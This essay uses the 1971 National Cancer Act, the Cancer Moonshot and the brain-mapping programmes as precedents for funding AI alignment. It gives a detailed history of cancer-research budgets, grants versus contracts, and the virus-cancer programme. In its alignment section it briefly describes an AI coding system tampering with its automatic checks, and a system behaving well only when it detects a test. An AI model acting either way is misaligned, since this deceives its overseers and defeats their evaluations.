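# The War on Cancer, the Cancer Moonshot, the BRAIN Initiative and the Human Connectome Project as Precedents for AI Alignment

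## What were the wars on cancer and the brain, and why are they compared with AI alignment?

Between 1971 and 2016 the United States government launched four large research programmes on cancer and the brain, each before researchers understood the basic mechanisms of the problem. The best known began on 23 December 1971, when President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. Journalists were already calling the effort the "war on cancer". In 2010 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began funding the Human Connectome Project; a connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in 2013 to pay for instruments that record and map brain activity. In 2016 he put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of the Cancer Moonshot. A "moonshot", named after the Apollo landings, is a large programme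 with a bold stated goal and usually a date.

These programmes are relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment has an urgent goal and substantial funding, but many of its researchers doubt that it has an established science. Its funders therefore face a choice that Congress also faced in 1971, whether to spend heavily now or wait until researchers know more.

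| Programme | Stated goal | Money | What researchers did not understand at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Act (1971) | The "conquest" of cancer | Up to $1.5 billion over three years | Why a normal cell loses control of its growth |
| Human Connectome Project (2010) | A map of the connections between regions of the healthy adult brain | About $40 million over five years | How wiring gives rise to thought and behaviour, and how closely brain scans track the real wiring |
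| BRAIN Initiative (2013) | New tools that show brain cells and circuits at work | About $100 million proposed for the first year; a 2014 plan for the NIH asked for $4.5 billion over twelve years | How circuits of cells produce perception, memory and action |
| Cancer Moonshot (2016) | Ten years' worth of progress in five | $1.8 billion over seven years | Why newer treatments help some patients and fail others |

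These sums are not adjusted for inflation. In 2016 prices, the 1971 Act's three-year ceiling comes to roughly $8 billion, several times the Moonshot's. The goals also differed, since the two cancer programmes promised results for patients, while the brain programmes promised maps and tools that would provide basic understanding, though their backers hoped for treatments too. By basic understanding I mean knowledge of causes and mechanisms good enough to predict what an intervention will do.

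### The Apollo contrast

Campaigners for the War on Cancer drew their argument from the moon landing of July 1969. That December, a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* told President Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a Boston doctor who pioneered drug treatment for childhood leukaemia. According to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's War On Cancer Has Lessons For Biden's New Push*, Farber wrote that the only things missing were the will to do it, and funding and "comprehensive planning" like those behind the landing. Nixon made the same comparison in his State of the Union address of 22 January 1971, when he asked for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". *Cell Fusion in the War on Cancer* dates these words correctly, but Aberlin's *Shooting for the Moon* places them at the signing of the National Cancer Act eleven months later. Aberlin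 compares them with Obama's call in January 2016 to "make America the country that cures cancer once and for all".

Many scientists thought the comparison with Apollo was false. Philip Lee, a former assistant secretary of health, objected that Apollo had mainly required money, people and facilities to put together knowledge that the country already had. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared an all-out effort against cancer to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Histories of the Act place the remark in the 1971 debate, but Bunk quotes it without saying where Spiegelman made it.

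Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971) reported that in February 1971 Spiegelman was one of the scientists most excited by a new enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. He had found it in eight cancer-causing viruses and was following its activity in some 120 leukaemia patients, and he told the magazine that the work was yielding "central information about the nature of the cancer cell". His objection is therefore best read as one about order, that scientists should find the laws before they build the rocket.

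Newton's laws let Apollo's engineers calculate a spacecraft's path before launch from its mass and the thrust of its engines. When a part failed, they could work out why using physics that nobody disputed. Cancer doctors had no equivalent theory. They knew that a tumour consists of cells that have lost their growth controls, and by Newsweek's account they counted nearly 200 different diseases as cancer. They suspected radiation, chemicals and viruses as causes, but did not know how any of these made a healthy cell malignant, or why the immune system so often failed to attack malignant cells. They could learn what a new drug would do to patients only by giving it to them.

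Craig Thompson, then president of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, drew the same contrast some fifty years later. In the centre's *Mission Possible?*, he calls the moon landing "primarily a spectacular engineering effort" for which NASA already had the physics, whereas cancer researchers still do not understand all of the basic science they would need to engineer a solution. His version is milder than Spiegelman's because cancer researchers understood a great deal by then.

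In *Moonshot Science*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) generalise this contrast, arguing that large programmes succeed when scientists already understand the problem well enough to concentrate on engineering. Physicists had understood nuclear fission since the late 1930s, before the Manhattan Project set out to build the atomic bomb. When the Human Genome Project began, scientists knew the structure of DNA and had several methods of reading it. Researchers had studied retroviruses for decades before AIDS appeared, so they found the virus in 1983, two years after the first reported cases, and doctors had a drug by 1987.

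This rule is plausible, but it relies on hindsight. Casadevall and Fang know which programmes succeeded, and it is easy to conclude afterwards that a successful programme had sufficient science behind it. Their AIDS example also slightly weakens their case. Chemists first made AZT, the 1987 drug, in 1964 for use against cancer, so a disappointing search in one field produced a treatment for another.

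The harder question is how much understanding is enough, and on this the two sides in 1971 were closer than their slogans suggest. The Senate's panel of consultants, whose report led to the Act, conceded that scientists did not fully understand cancer. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), the panel argued that the advances of the previous decade had opened more promising lines of research than had ever existed. Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who chaired the panel, recalled in 1995 that "we didn't know what any of those things were", meaning cancer and the other major diseases, and that basic research had to come before cures. He was speaking twenty-four years later and had a reputation to defend, but his account fits the panel's concession. Schmidt agreed with Spiegelman that scientists did not yet understand cancer, but drew the opposite conclusion about the money.

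Unlike a moon landing, cancer research can also justify its funding through partial success, since a treatment that helps one patient in five is well worth having. In 1971 doctors already had some thirty drugs that could shrink tumours, most of them developed without a full understanding of the disease.

### What AI alignment is

Developers shape the behaviour of a modern AI system through training rather than writing it line by line. They build a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values, and gradually change those values until the outputs score well, for example by predicting the next word of a text, satisfying a human rater or completing a task. This process leaves no statement of the system's purpose that anyone can read afterwards. Suppose a developer rewards a coding system whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks. The system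 may learn to write correct programs, or it may learn to tamper with the checks, and if nobody looks closely, both earn the same score. Alignment researchers try to produce the first result, distinguish it from the second, and make it hold in situations that training never covered. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the task as one of motivation. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he focuses on the technical side of what he considers the highest-stakes version of the problem, while granting that other sides matter just as much.

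Some researchers think that alignment lacks a basic science. An aircraft designer can calculate whether a wing will hold before anyone builds it, but an alignment researcher cannot calculate from a training recipe what the finished system will do when its circumstances change. Developers instead train the system, test it and correct what they find. Researchers also disagree about what it means for a network to have a goal. The term "pre-paradigmatic", which comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's work, describes fields whose members do not yet share basic concepts, methods and standards of success. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, predicts human extinction if developers build AI far beyond human ability with "anything like the field's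 current technical understanding or methods". That forecast also depends on several premises about how such systems would behave, so one can reject it and still accept that alignment has no predictive theory.

### Three versions of one claim

The contrast with Apollo suggests that, in general, money cannot buy a solution before the science exists. This claim has practical importance for alignment, which already receives substantial money and effort according to *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, late November 2026). The claim combines three different predictions, and evidence for one can count against another.

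On the simplest reading, the money is wasted because funders pay for projects that lead nowhere and the field ends up about where it would have been without them. A missed deadline is weak evidence of waste. Frank Rauscher, a senior official at the National Cancer Institute, told Newsweek in 1971 that cutting cancer mortality by a third by 1980 was a "very real" target. If deaths did not fall on that schedule, Rauscher forecast badly, but the research may still have been worth its price. To show waste, a critic has to compare the results with what a smaller budget would have produced, which nobody can observe.

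A more hopeful reading is that the money buys the science instead of the solution. Thompson sees the 1971 Act this way, as an investment that paid dividends over time. He points out that within ten years Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had found the first cancer-causing genes in normal cells. Casadevall and Fang agree, and end by recommending the 2016 Moonshot in spite of their own rule, because programmes that miss their target still produce useful knowledge. Thompson's testimony calls for some caution, because Schmidt sat on his centre's board and cancer centres depend partly on federal money. More importantly, a discovery that came after the Act did not necessarily come because of it. The enzyme that so excited Spiegelman was discovered in 1970, before the Act.

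Even if this reading is right about cancer, it may reassure alignment funders less than it seems to. Cancer knowledge that arrives thirty years late still saves patients. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human arriving within a year or two. If they are even roughly right, alignment research that arrives after such AI is built will be too late, so how quickly funding produces understanding matters as much as whether it does.

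The third version is the most pessimistic, because it implies that a funder could do better by spending less. In this version, money draws people into a field faster than the field can supply good questions, and they fill it with poor work. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, predicted that the cancer bill would bring "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity". Critics of the 2016 Moonshot also feared that the public would lose confidence in science if no cure came.

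Some alignment researchers have similar worries. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and funding in AI safety reward unambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that one ambitious line of work, reverse-engineering neural networks, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. They disagree about which way incentives have skewed research, and neither offers a measurement. Their exchange shows that people in alignment already take seriously the possibility that misdirected effort has harmed the field.

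One programme can fit more than one of these versions. Some of its projects may found a new science while others fill the journals with papers of little value, so it helps to ask how laboratories got each part of the funding.

### Grants, contracts and measures of success

In investigator-initiated research, scientists choose a problem and propose a project, other scientists review the proposal, and a funder pays for the work, usually with a grant. A grant supports a line of work and leaves the scientist free to change course. For example, Howard Temin of the University of Wisconsin suspected for more than six years that some cancer viruses make DNA from their RNA. Colleagues did not believe his findings, but he kept working until he and Satoshi Mizutani found the RNA-copying enzyme that does it. No funder would have thought to order this result, because accepted theory seemed to forbid it.

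In directed research, the funder sets the goals and tasks, and often buys the work through contracts that specify what the laboratory must deliver. The search for cancer drugs worked largely this way. In 1971, researchers were screening about 15,000 compounds a year, a job that a manager can specify in advance and divide among laboratories. Rettig traces the National Cancer Institute's heavy use of contracts to its drug programme and to disputes over who should review the contracts.

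The two distinctions do not match exactly. A funder can invite grant proposals on a topic it chooses, which directs scientists without dictating their tasks, and much of the spending since 1971 has taken this form. According to *The Grand Challenges Discourse*, a study of the language of science policy, "mission-oriented" originally described the research of federal agencies and laboratories, but from the late 1960s people also applied it to basic research with some outside goal. The term is therefore a poor guide to who chose a programme's experiments.

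Finally, a measure of success is an outcome that shows whether a field is progressing and that researchers cannot easily distort. The clearest example is deaths in a randomised trial, where researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or the existing one and count how many in each group die. Enthusiasm can bias a doctor's reading of a scan, but it has much less effect on a count of deaths. The number of published papers would be a poor measure, since researchers can raise it at will. Apollo had an excellent measure, as the astronauts either came home or did not. Alignment has no measure this clear. The obvious candidate is a score on tests of good behaviour, but a system that behaved well only when it detected a test would get a perfect score.

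## What did the National Cancer Act of 1971 promise, and where did the money go?

In 1971, Congress argued mainly about which agency should run the cancer programme. The question of whether to fund research through grants or contracts was also before Congress, but hardly anyone debated it in detail. Rettig attributes this narrow debate to a small group of private citizens who had largely set the agenda before the first hearing.

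Their leader was Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had run a successful dress-pattern business in the Depression and then married Albert Lasker, an advertising millionaire. In 1943 she asked the American Society for the Control of Cancer how much it spent on research, and learned that it spent nothing. The Laskers and their business friends reorganised its fundraising, and the annual drive raised $4.3 million in 1945, up from about $356,000 in 1943. They insisted that a quarter of the 1945 money go to research. They also thought progress against cancer was too important to leave to cautious doctors and scientists, so they then forced the physicians who ran the charity, by now the American Cancer Society, to share its board equally with lay members.

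Lasker and her allies in Congress won the NIH a long run of budget increases. When these slowed in the late 1960s, she looked for a way to restart them. In April 1970 the Senate, at the request of the Texas Democrat Ralph Yarborough, set up a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, chaired by Benno Schmidt. Lasker dominated the choice of its 26 members, so the campaign had picked the people who would judge whether cancer research deserved more money.

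In its report that November, the panel asked for a National Cancer Authority, independent of the NIH, with a legal mission of "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time". It also asked for a comprehensive national plan and a budget that would rise from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to between $800 million and $1 billion by fiscal 1976.

The panel justified the expense by pointing to recent advances, some of which were real. Before drug treatment, half of all children with acute leukaemia died within four months; by the 1970s, median survival at many clinics was about three years. But childhood leukaemia is rare. For the common solid tumours, the panel's scientific report quoted a member who thought that progress would come mainly from surgery in the present, from drugs in the intermediate future, and from immunology and genetics only in the long term. That forecast, which implied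 decades of work, has held up well. The panel's most concrete promise was that the share of patients who survived five years would rise from one in three to one in two if everyone received the best diagnosis and treatment already available.

Yarborough had already lost his seat when the panel presented its report in December, and the press paid the report little attention. Seven weeks later Nixon made his comparison with the atom bomb and the moon landing and asked Congress for an extra $100 million, though he did not yet want a new law. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced the panel's bill three days later. The campaign lost momentum in early spring but recovered it on 20 April, when the advice columnist Ann Landers supported it in newspapers across the country. In May the White House gave in and backed its own bill, which by June it had revised to match what the panel wanted.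 The Senate passed it by 79 votes to 1.

In the House, Paul Rogers held four weeks of hearings and produced a version that kept the National Cancer Institute inside the NIH. The House passed it 350 to 5. The two chambers compromised in December. The final Senate vote was 85 to 0, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Fact Book* (1975). The most optimistic supporters promised a cure by 1976, the country's two-hundredth birthday.

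### What the scientists won and lost

The argument over whether to direct medical research at particular diseases began before the bill. In 1945 a medical committee advising Vannevar Bush, who was planning American science for the post-war years, compared two approaches. Coordinated attacks on particular diseases had produced wartime drugs against malaria, while the committee credited penicillin to independent study of how the body and its parasites work. It preferred independent study and concluded that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive". Sidney Farber, who became Lasker's chief scientific ally, complained in 1952 that laboratory research had run far ahead of its use. He thought compounds that might help patients were going untried because there were too few teams and facilities to test them. Lasker's circle added that the major diseases killed too many people for the world to wait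 until all the basic science was finished.

In 1971 the scientists focused their objections on the proposed separate cancer agency. They argued that cancer research drew on the rest of biology, so separating the two would weaken both, and that advocates for other diseases would soon want their own agencies. They won this argument, and the act did not create a separate agency.

They did much worse on everything else. It was awkward to argue that money could not buy a solution, because people could then ask whether money bought any medical progress. Scientists who objected that cancer would take funds from other fields sounded as if they were defending their own budgets. The NIH was part of the administration, so it could not lead the opposition in public. Its director, Robert Marston, accepted the panel's claim about new opportunities, as did Nixon's science adviser, Edward David. Rettig thinks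 the claim was true but nearly useless. Scientists did know more about cancer in 1971 than ever before, but the same would have been true in 1966 or 1976, so Congress could not use the claim to judge whether this was the moment to spend.

Directed research received little scrutiny. Some witnesses defended peer review and criticised contracts, but only in general terms, and nobody analysed what the existing contract programmes had achieved. Rettig blames the scientists for arguing by anecdote when a proper analysis might have swayed the House. The final votes were so lopsided that I doubt an analysis would have changed much, except perhaps the wording on contracts.

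Schmidt later insisted that the scientists had misjudged him. He recalled knowing that basic research had to come first, and in 1995 he told interviewers that opponents had accused his group of "taking money from other things for cancer" and of planning to waste it on premature applied work. Memorial Sloan Kettering, whose board he sat on, says neither charge was true.

The second charge looks unfair to Schmidt personally. The Cancer Letter (2023) quotes an early report from his years as a presidential adviser in which he and his colleagues wrote that they were "not in search of a magic bullet" and wanted to put the country's best brains to work on cancer. The report is better evidence than a recollection two decades later.

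The first charge is better supported. Between 1971 and 1976 the cancer institute's share of funding for NIH research institutes and divisions rose from 20% to 35%. Funding for General Medical Sciences, the institute closest to basic biology, rose from $160 million to $187 million, a cut of about a sixth after inflation. Supporters of the cancer programme replied that nobody could prove the money had come from other fields, and that Schmidt himself had lobbied for the other institutes. Both replies are fair, but the squeeze on other research that scientists had predicted did happen.

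### How much money there was

The Act authorised $1.59 billion over three years. The usual figure of $1.5 billion leaves out a separate allowance for cancer control, the work of spreading existing methods of prevention, detection and treatment. An authorisation is only a ceiling, and Congress votes the actual money each year. The table gives Rettig's figures for those appropriations, and the last column converts them into 1971 dollars using the consumer price index.

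| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ million) | Increase on previous year | In 1971 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 233 | 29% | 233 |
| 1972 | 379 | 62% | 367 |
| 1973 | 492 | 30% | 449 |
| 1974 | 527 | 7% | 433 |
| 1975 | 692 | 31% | 521 |
| 1976 | 762 | 10% | 542 |
| 1977 | 815 | 7% | 545 |

The table omits the $154 million that covered July to September 1976, when the government moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October. The National Cancer Institute's *Appropriations of the NCI 1973-2000* gives $551 million for 1974, which would make that year level with 1973 after inflation instead of slightly below it. The institute's commitments were also less smooth than its appropriations, at only $431 million in 1973 and then $581 million in 1974.

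The budget therefore grew 3.5-fold in six years, but only about 2.3-fold after inflation, and nearly all of that growth came by 1975. The institute's appropriation reached $1 billion in 1980, then slipped to $988 million in 1983, which was worth about a quarter less than the 1977 budget after inflation. Funding for the war on cancer thus rose quickly for four or five years, then entered a long plateau during which inflation reduced its value.

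### Who controlled it

Although the institute stayed inside the NIH, the Act gave it much of the independence the panel had wanted. Its director sends the annual budget request straight to the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. The NIH and the health department may comment on the request but cannot change it. This arrangement, known as the bypass, protected cancer's priority and also meant that no official below the White House could weigh cancer against the rest of medicine.

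The Act also created the President's Cancer Panel, three people who report directly to the president. Ancher Nelsen, a House Republican, devised it late in the negotiations, and Congress held no hearings on it. Schmidt resisted the idea because he wanted the institute's director to have that access. Schmidt then became the panel's first chairman and the most powerful person in the programme. By May 1972 he had helped remove the institute's director, Carl Baker, and replace him with Frank Rauscher, the virologist who had given Newsweek the hopeful forecast for 1980. A former member of the institute's advisory board said in 1974 that Schmidt headed the programme and Rauscher was its "executive director".

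The Act made the leadership of the NIH less stable. Once Congress had made the cancer director a presidential appointee, it had to do the same for the head of the NIH. Nixon dismissed the NIH director, Robert Marston, after the 1972 election, and the Ford administration fired his successor in January 1975, less than two years into the job.

The most lasting thing the Act paid for was probably the network of cancer centres, which combine research with advanced treatment. The country had three that qualified as "comprehensive" in 1971 and nineteen by 1976. In fiscal 1975 the seventeen then recognised received $149 million, about a fifth of the institute's budget, with two-thirds of the $149 million coming as research grants. Congress had wanted most Americans to live within 120 miles of a centre, but the institute chose places with established scientific strength. Government auditors reported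 in 1976 that the first seventeen were not spread across the country as Congress had intended.

It is harder to say how much of this network the Act caused. Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer*, an account from one of the early centres, in Seattle, quotes the deputy director, Fred Appelbaum, as saying that without the Act "the Hutch would not exist". It also quotes Robert Day, who led the centre from 1981 to 1997, as saying that its founder was well on his way before the Act. By 1971 the founder was close to winning approval for a $5 million building through an older federal programme. Day gives most of the credit for the centre's later standing to one scientist, Donnall Thomas, who developed bone marrow transplantation there. The Act seems to have made the Seattle centre larger and more secure, and may have made the centre possible, but Day's account is more specific than Appelbaum's.

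### The five-year plan

Congress told the institute to write a five-year plan, and Baker started one before the bill had passed. He had done something similar on a smaller scale for the institute's virus programme, which he and two colleagues planned in three weeks. This time about 250 scientists on forty panels met for three-day conferences over four months. The planners began with one goal, reducing the number of people who get cancer, suffer from it and die of it. They divided the goal into seven objectives and the objectives into thirty-five approaches, and kept dividing until they reached individual project areas. The plan filled seven volumes, one for each objective. Rettig calls it the largest planning exercise in biomedical research up to that time.

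Scientists disliked the plan at once. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences' Institute of Medicine, led by the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, reviewed it. The committee's main complaint was that the plan gave the impression that a headquarters could direct the work and that researchers already had most of the important ideas, which left too little room for surprises. Time reported that many doctors were rallying against the programme's aims and would agree with Nixon's own remark in March 1973 that "simply throwing money at problems does not solve anything."

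Thomas's committee was right about the plan, but the plan mattered little. Schmidt discussed it in his report for the President's Cancer Panel (1976), after James Watson had reportedly called the national programme a "sham". Schmidt took Watson to mean the plan. He guessed that most scientists would be happier if it had never existed, and argued that it did not decide what anyone studied. Applicants proposed projects, other scientists reviewed them, and the plan mainly helped officials explain the programme to Congress and the budget office.

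Schmidt had an interest in calming his critics, but Rettig, who had none, reached the same conclusion. The plan helped explain the programme and set general directions, but hardly anyone used it to manage day-to-day research. The war on cancer was far less centralised than a reader of its founding documents would think.

### Was it a basic-science programme?

The institute's accounts show more clearly how it spent the money. The next table compares research grants with contracts for research and research support, leaving out spending on buildings, training and cancer control.

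| Fiscal year | Research grants ($ million) | Contracts ($ million) | Grants as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 80 | 51 | 61% |
| 1971 | 97 | 78 | 55% |
| 1972 | 125 | 123 | 50% |
| 1973 | 166 | 136 | 55% |
| 1974 | 220 | 180 | 55% |
| 1975 | 271 | 200 | 58% |

Rauscher told scientists in 1974 that the split between grants and contracts had moved from 50-50 in 1972 to 55-45 in favour of grants. That was accurate, but the grant share had been at its lowest in 1972. In the first two years of new money, contracts had more than doubled while grants rose by a little over half, and in 1975 the grant share was still slightly below its 1970 level. According to *Funding impact of the National Cancer Act and beyond*, grants of all kinds rose from $93 million in 1970 to over $416 million in 1978, when they made up more than 60% of the institute's research spending outside its own laboratories.

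Contracts were also a mixed category. In 1975, about $106 million in contracts went to research and $82 million to research support, such as supplies and services. Across all contracts, including those for cancer control, companies received 37% of the money and universities 28%. Critics therefore had some basis for associating contracts with industry, but many of those companies were testing compounds or producing materials that professors would not have applied for grants to make.

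Grant applicants also became much more likely to be funded. In 1970 the institute funded 91 new applications, about a quarter of those its reviewers had approved. In 1975 it funded 581, or 59%.

For judging the "war", the division between basic research and other spending matters more than the division between grants and contracts. According to Schmidt's report, the institute spent $396 million on basic research in 1976, or 52% of its budget, compared with $241 million on treatment research and $54 million on cancer control. In 1970 it spent less than $100 million on basic research out of about $180 million. The Act therefore roughly quadrupled spending on basic research, before adjusting for inflation, and left its share of the budget about the same.

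Schmidt chose what to count as basic research. His total includes $79 million of contracts, mainly for the virus programme, in which the institute's own staff chose the lines of work, and $30 million for buildings and fellowships. The part closest to the scientists' ideal, grants for basic research that they had proposed themselves, came to about $210 million, or 28% of the whole budget. Schmidt had little reason to exaggerate, though. Some scientists accused him of neglecting basic research, but at a Senate hearing he had also faced the question of whether the country could "afford so much basic research".

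Based on these figures, the war on cancer was partly a basic-science programme from the beginning, and a larger one than its slogans or its critics implied. But close to half the money went to treatment research, cancer control and other work meant to help patients sooner, and the institute's managers chose much of the science.

Neither the scientists nor the managers took much interest in environmental causes of cancer, and the institute paid them little attention until 1974. Critics said that chemicals in the environment caused most cancers and that the institute should identify them so that regulators could ban them, which would not require understanding the mechanism. Few scientists worked on the subject, so no strong group was applying for grants or lobbying for it. Testing each compound took three years, some 750 laboratory animals and about $150,000, and often gave no clear answer.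 By 1976 the institute was spending $120 million on environmental causes of cancer, a figure that overlaps with its spending on basic research. Schmidt remarked that even for cigarettes, where the proof was complete, nobody had yet managed to reduce total use.

The cancer control programme was meant to fulfil the panel's promise that existing knowledge could save many more lives. The House had revived the programme during the negotiations, and its budget rose from $5 million in 1973 to $34 million in 1974. But doctors disagreed about which existing methods worked. The programme's best-known project offered breast examinations and X-rays to more than 270,000 women. In The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, the oncologist Otis Brawley describes it as an example of science that officials put into practice too fast. Nobody had fully assessed the value of the X-rays, and many of the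 radiologists and pathologists lacked the training to read the results. A reference pathologist later re-examined 506 very small growths that the project had found and concluded that 66 were not cancer, even at its earliest stage. Almost all of those 66 women had already had treatment, usually a radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes under the arm.

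## What came of the bet that viruses cause human cancer?

The search for a human cancer virus was the part of the war on cancer that most resembled Apollo. Its managers had a definite goal, a vaccine, and planned the stages towards it. They began in 1964, seven years before the National Cancer Act, and had no vaccine when the programme wound down around 1980. But by then some of the scientists it funded had helped to discover how a normal cell turns malignant.

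### Why a virus looked likely

In 1911 Peyton Rous, of the Rockefeller Institute in New York, ground up a tumour from a hen and passed it through filters that held back anything as large as a bacterium. The filtered liquid still gave healthy chickens the same tumour, so the cause was probably a virus. Few cancer researchers followed him, partly because doctors never saw cancer pass from one patient to another. Interest revived in 1953, when other laboratories confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a cell-free extract could give mice leukaemia. Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* lists the discoveries of the next four years, including more mouse leukaemia viruses and a virus that caused 23 types of tumour in hamsters.

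The polio vaccine made the idea look practical. In an interview with the Cancer History Project, the historian Robin Scheffler explains that an aggressive charity campaign had produced the vaccine much sooner than most experts expected. The campaign also left many trained virologists looking for a new problem. By 1964 researchers had connected a virus with Burkitt's lymphoma, a cancer of African children. If viruses caused cancer in people as they did in chickens and mice, planners could hope for a vaccine that prevented some cancers before anyone knew how a virus made a cell malignant.

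The evidence in people was much weaker. The classic way to prove that a germ causes a disease is to infect a healthy subject with it, but nobody could do that to a person with a suspected cancer virus. Eminent virologists such as Macfarlane Burnet thought the link unproven, and many cancer doctors saw the search as a distraction from treatment. Scheffler compares the effort to a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". He searched medical journals and testimony to Congress for the discovery or consensus that had justified the programme, and found neither.

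Carl Baker, the official who did most to plan the programme, answered doubters by appealing to urgency. He would tell a meeting how many people had died of cancer in the last few minutes, and he argued that the institute should prepare for every stage, from discovery to mass production, without waiting for scientists to agree. It was sensible to look for a virus in 1964, but much less sensible to assume that one would be found.

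### Contracts and flow charts

The managers started with $10 million for the Special Virus Leukemia Program, which became the Special Virus Cancer Program in 1969. They borrowed planning methods from the Defense Department and NASA, and drew flow charts of the route to a vaccine, marking the points at which they would decide what to do next. They contracted out the work in the plan. Wade (1971) reported in the *Science* article *Special Virus Cancer Program* that the scientists who did the research regarded the charts as a harmless absurdity.

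The budget reached $36 million in fiscal 1971, about 15% of the institute's appropriation. According to The Cancer Letter's *Virology Contract Phaseout To Cut $5 Million In FY 1980*, spending on the contracts peaked at about $44 million in 1975. That was 6% of a much larger appropriation and, after inflation, less than the programme had spent on contracts in 1972. Most of the programme's growth therefore came before the National Cancer Act took effect, and most of the new money that followed went to other work.

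A few officials controlled the funds. Robert Huebner, a virologist who had moved to the institute in 1968, directed about $7.5 million in 1971, more than the NIH's virology reviewers awarded in a year. Panels with outside members were supposed to check the contracts, but Wade found that the rules favoured approval. A member could vote yes without explanation, an abstention counted with the majority, and a no vote required a written justification. Five of the nine members of Huebner's own panel held contracts from him.

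Contracts did suit the production of research materials. Laboratories in the 1950s often used mislabelled or contaminated cells, and nobody produced tumour viruses in the quantities that researchers would need. The programme paid for standard cells, viruses and antibodies. Even Wade's sources, most of them hostile, gave Huebner credit for his work on viral proteins. The work cost about $1 million per gram of protein, and the sources doubted that grant reviewers would ever have funded it.

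The search kept producing false alarms. In 1971, three teams with programme contracts each announced a probable human cancer virus. One was at the M. D. Anderson Institute in Houston, which had received about $2.7 million since 1965. Huebner's side of the programme soon concluded that the Houston virus came from mice and had contaminated the cell culture. Rivals dismissed a second team's virus as a cat virus, because the team had grown human cancer cells in cats. As late as February 1975, The Cancer Letter ran the headline "NCI Is Convinced It Has Isolated Human Cancer Virus" beside *NCI To Slow New Center Development To Assure Funding For Existing Commitments* (1975).

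### The Zinder committee

Complaints from scientists eventually reached the institute's advisory board, and in March 1973 Frank Rauscher, by then the institute's director, appointed a committee to review the programme. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University chaired it, and most of its members did not work mainly on cancer viruses. The committee delivered its final report in March 1974.

They accepted the scientific case for studying viruses and thought a virus probably caused some human cancers, but they objected to how the programme spent its money. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, the programme paid out $42 million in fiscal 1972 through 131 contracts, averaging about $320,000 each. The institute's other virology money, $7 million, went to about 100 grants averaging $70,000 each. One small circle of scientists thus received most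 of what the institute spent on virology.

The committee also found that members of the review groups generally held generous contracts, and that until June 1973 contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own work. Renewal was almost automatic, which the committee blamed in part for the poor quality of some research. It wrote that the programme "seems to have become an end in itself". It criticised the programme's managers for assuming that researchers already knew enough about tumour viruses to control cancer quickly. It also rejected the vaccine as a goal, because scientists understood too little about cancer for the comparison with infectious disease to hold.

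The committee asked the institute to end every contract within three years and open the field to competition. It wanted new review groups with more than half their members from outside the institute, and it wanted staff to stop writing contracts that supported their own laboratories. Most research would move to grants, but the committee wanted to keep the supply of viruses, cells and animals, the meetings at which contractors shared results, and the large screening projects, which it thought could never win a grant and were "absolutely necessary".

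Cancer History Project (1974) reprints part of the institute's reply. Officials cited the 1,183 publications that contractors had produced in a year, which is a poor measure of success. They also argued that the law required them to use contracts, because the programme could buy only work that the government specified. That argument is hard to reconcile with the defence John Moloney, who had run the programme, gave of the same contracts five years later: "We never looked at it as directed research." Wade had already observed that much of the contract work was the same kind that grants supported, so many contractors seem to have had something like a grant without competing openly for it.

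The institute changed its procedures by setting up an advisory committee of outside scientists and a pool of sixty reviewers, with outsiders in the majority at every meeting. Money then moved gradually towards grants. Early in 1978 Arthur Upton, Rauscher's successor, decided to phase out contracts for basic research and keep them for materials and more applied work. The first contractors who had to apply for grants went before reviewers in June 1979, with mixed results. These reviews were the nearest thing to a test of the charge that the contractors were second-rate, but they settled little because this first group had the least time to prepare.

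### The discoveries, and who paid for them

Huebner and George Todaro, another of the programme's chiefs, published their oncogene theory in 1969. *Oncogene* was their word for a gene that can turn a normal cell into a cancer cell. *Kirsten Ras oncogene* describes their evidence, which came from inbred mice. Some strains often developed leukaemia as they aged and others seldom did, although nobody had exposed them to a known cause. The rates matched the amount of viral protein in their cells. Huebner and Todaro proposed that most or all vertebrates inherit the genes of an ancient virus, including the oncogene. In their theory, cells normally keep these genes switched off, but radiation, chemicals and ageing can switch them on.

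This explained why cancer could involve a virus and yet not spread like an infection. It also weakened the case for a conventional vaccine. Huebner's group found the viral protein in healthy mouse embryos, and the mice made no antibodies against it, because their immune systems treated it as part of the body.

In 1970 Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani found reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Temin had reason to expect such an enzyme, because a drug that interferes with DNA had stopped Rous's chicken virus from multiplying, even though the virus's genes are made of RNA. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the enzyme independently the same year, first in a mouse leukaemia virus. Viruses that reproduce by copying their RNA genes into DNA are now called retroviruses. The discovery explained how a virus could insert its genes permanently into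 a cell's DNA, and laboratories could use the enzyme to make DNA copies of any RNA they wanted to study.

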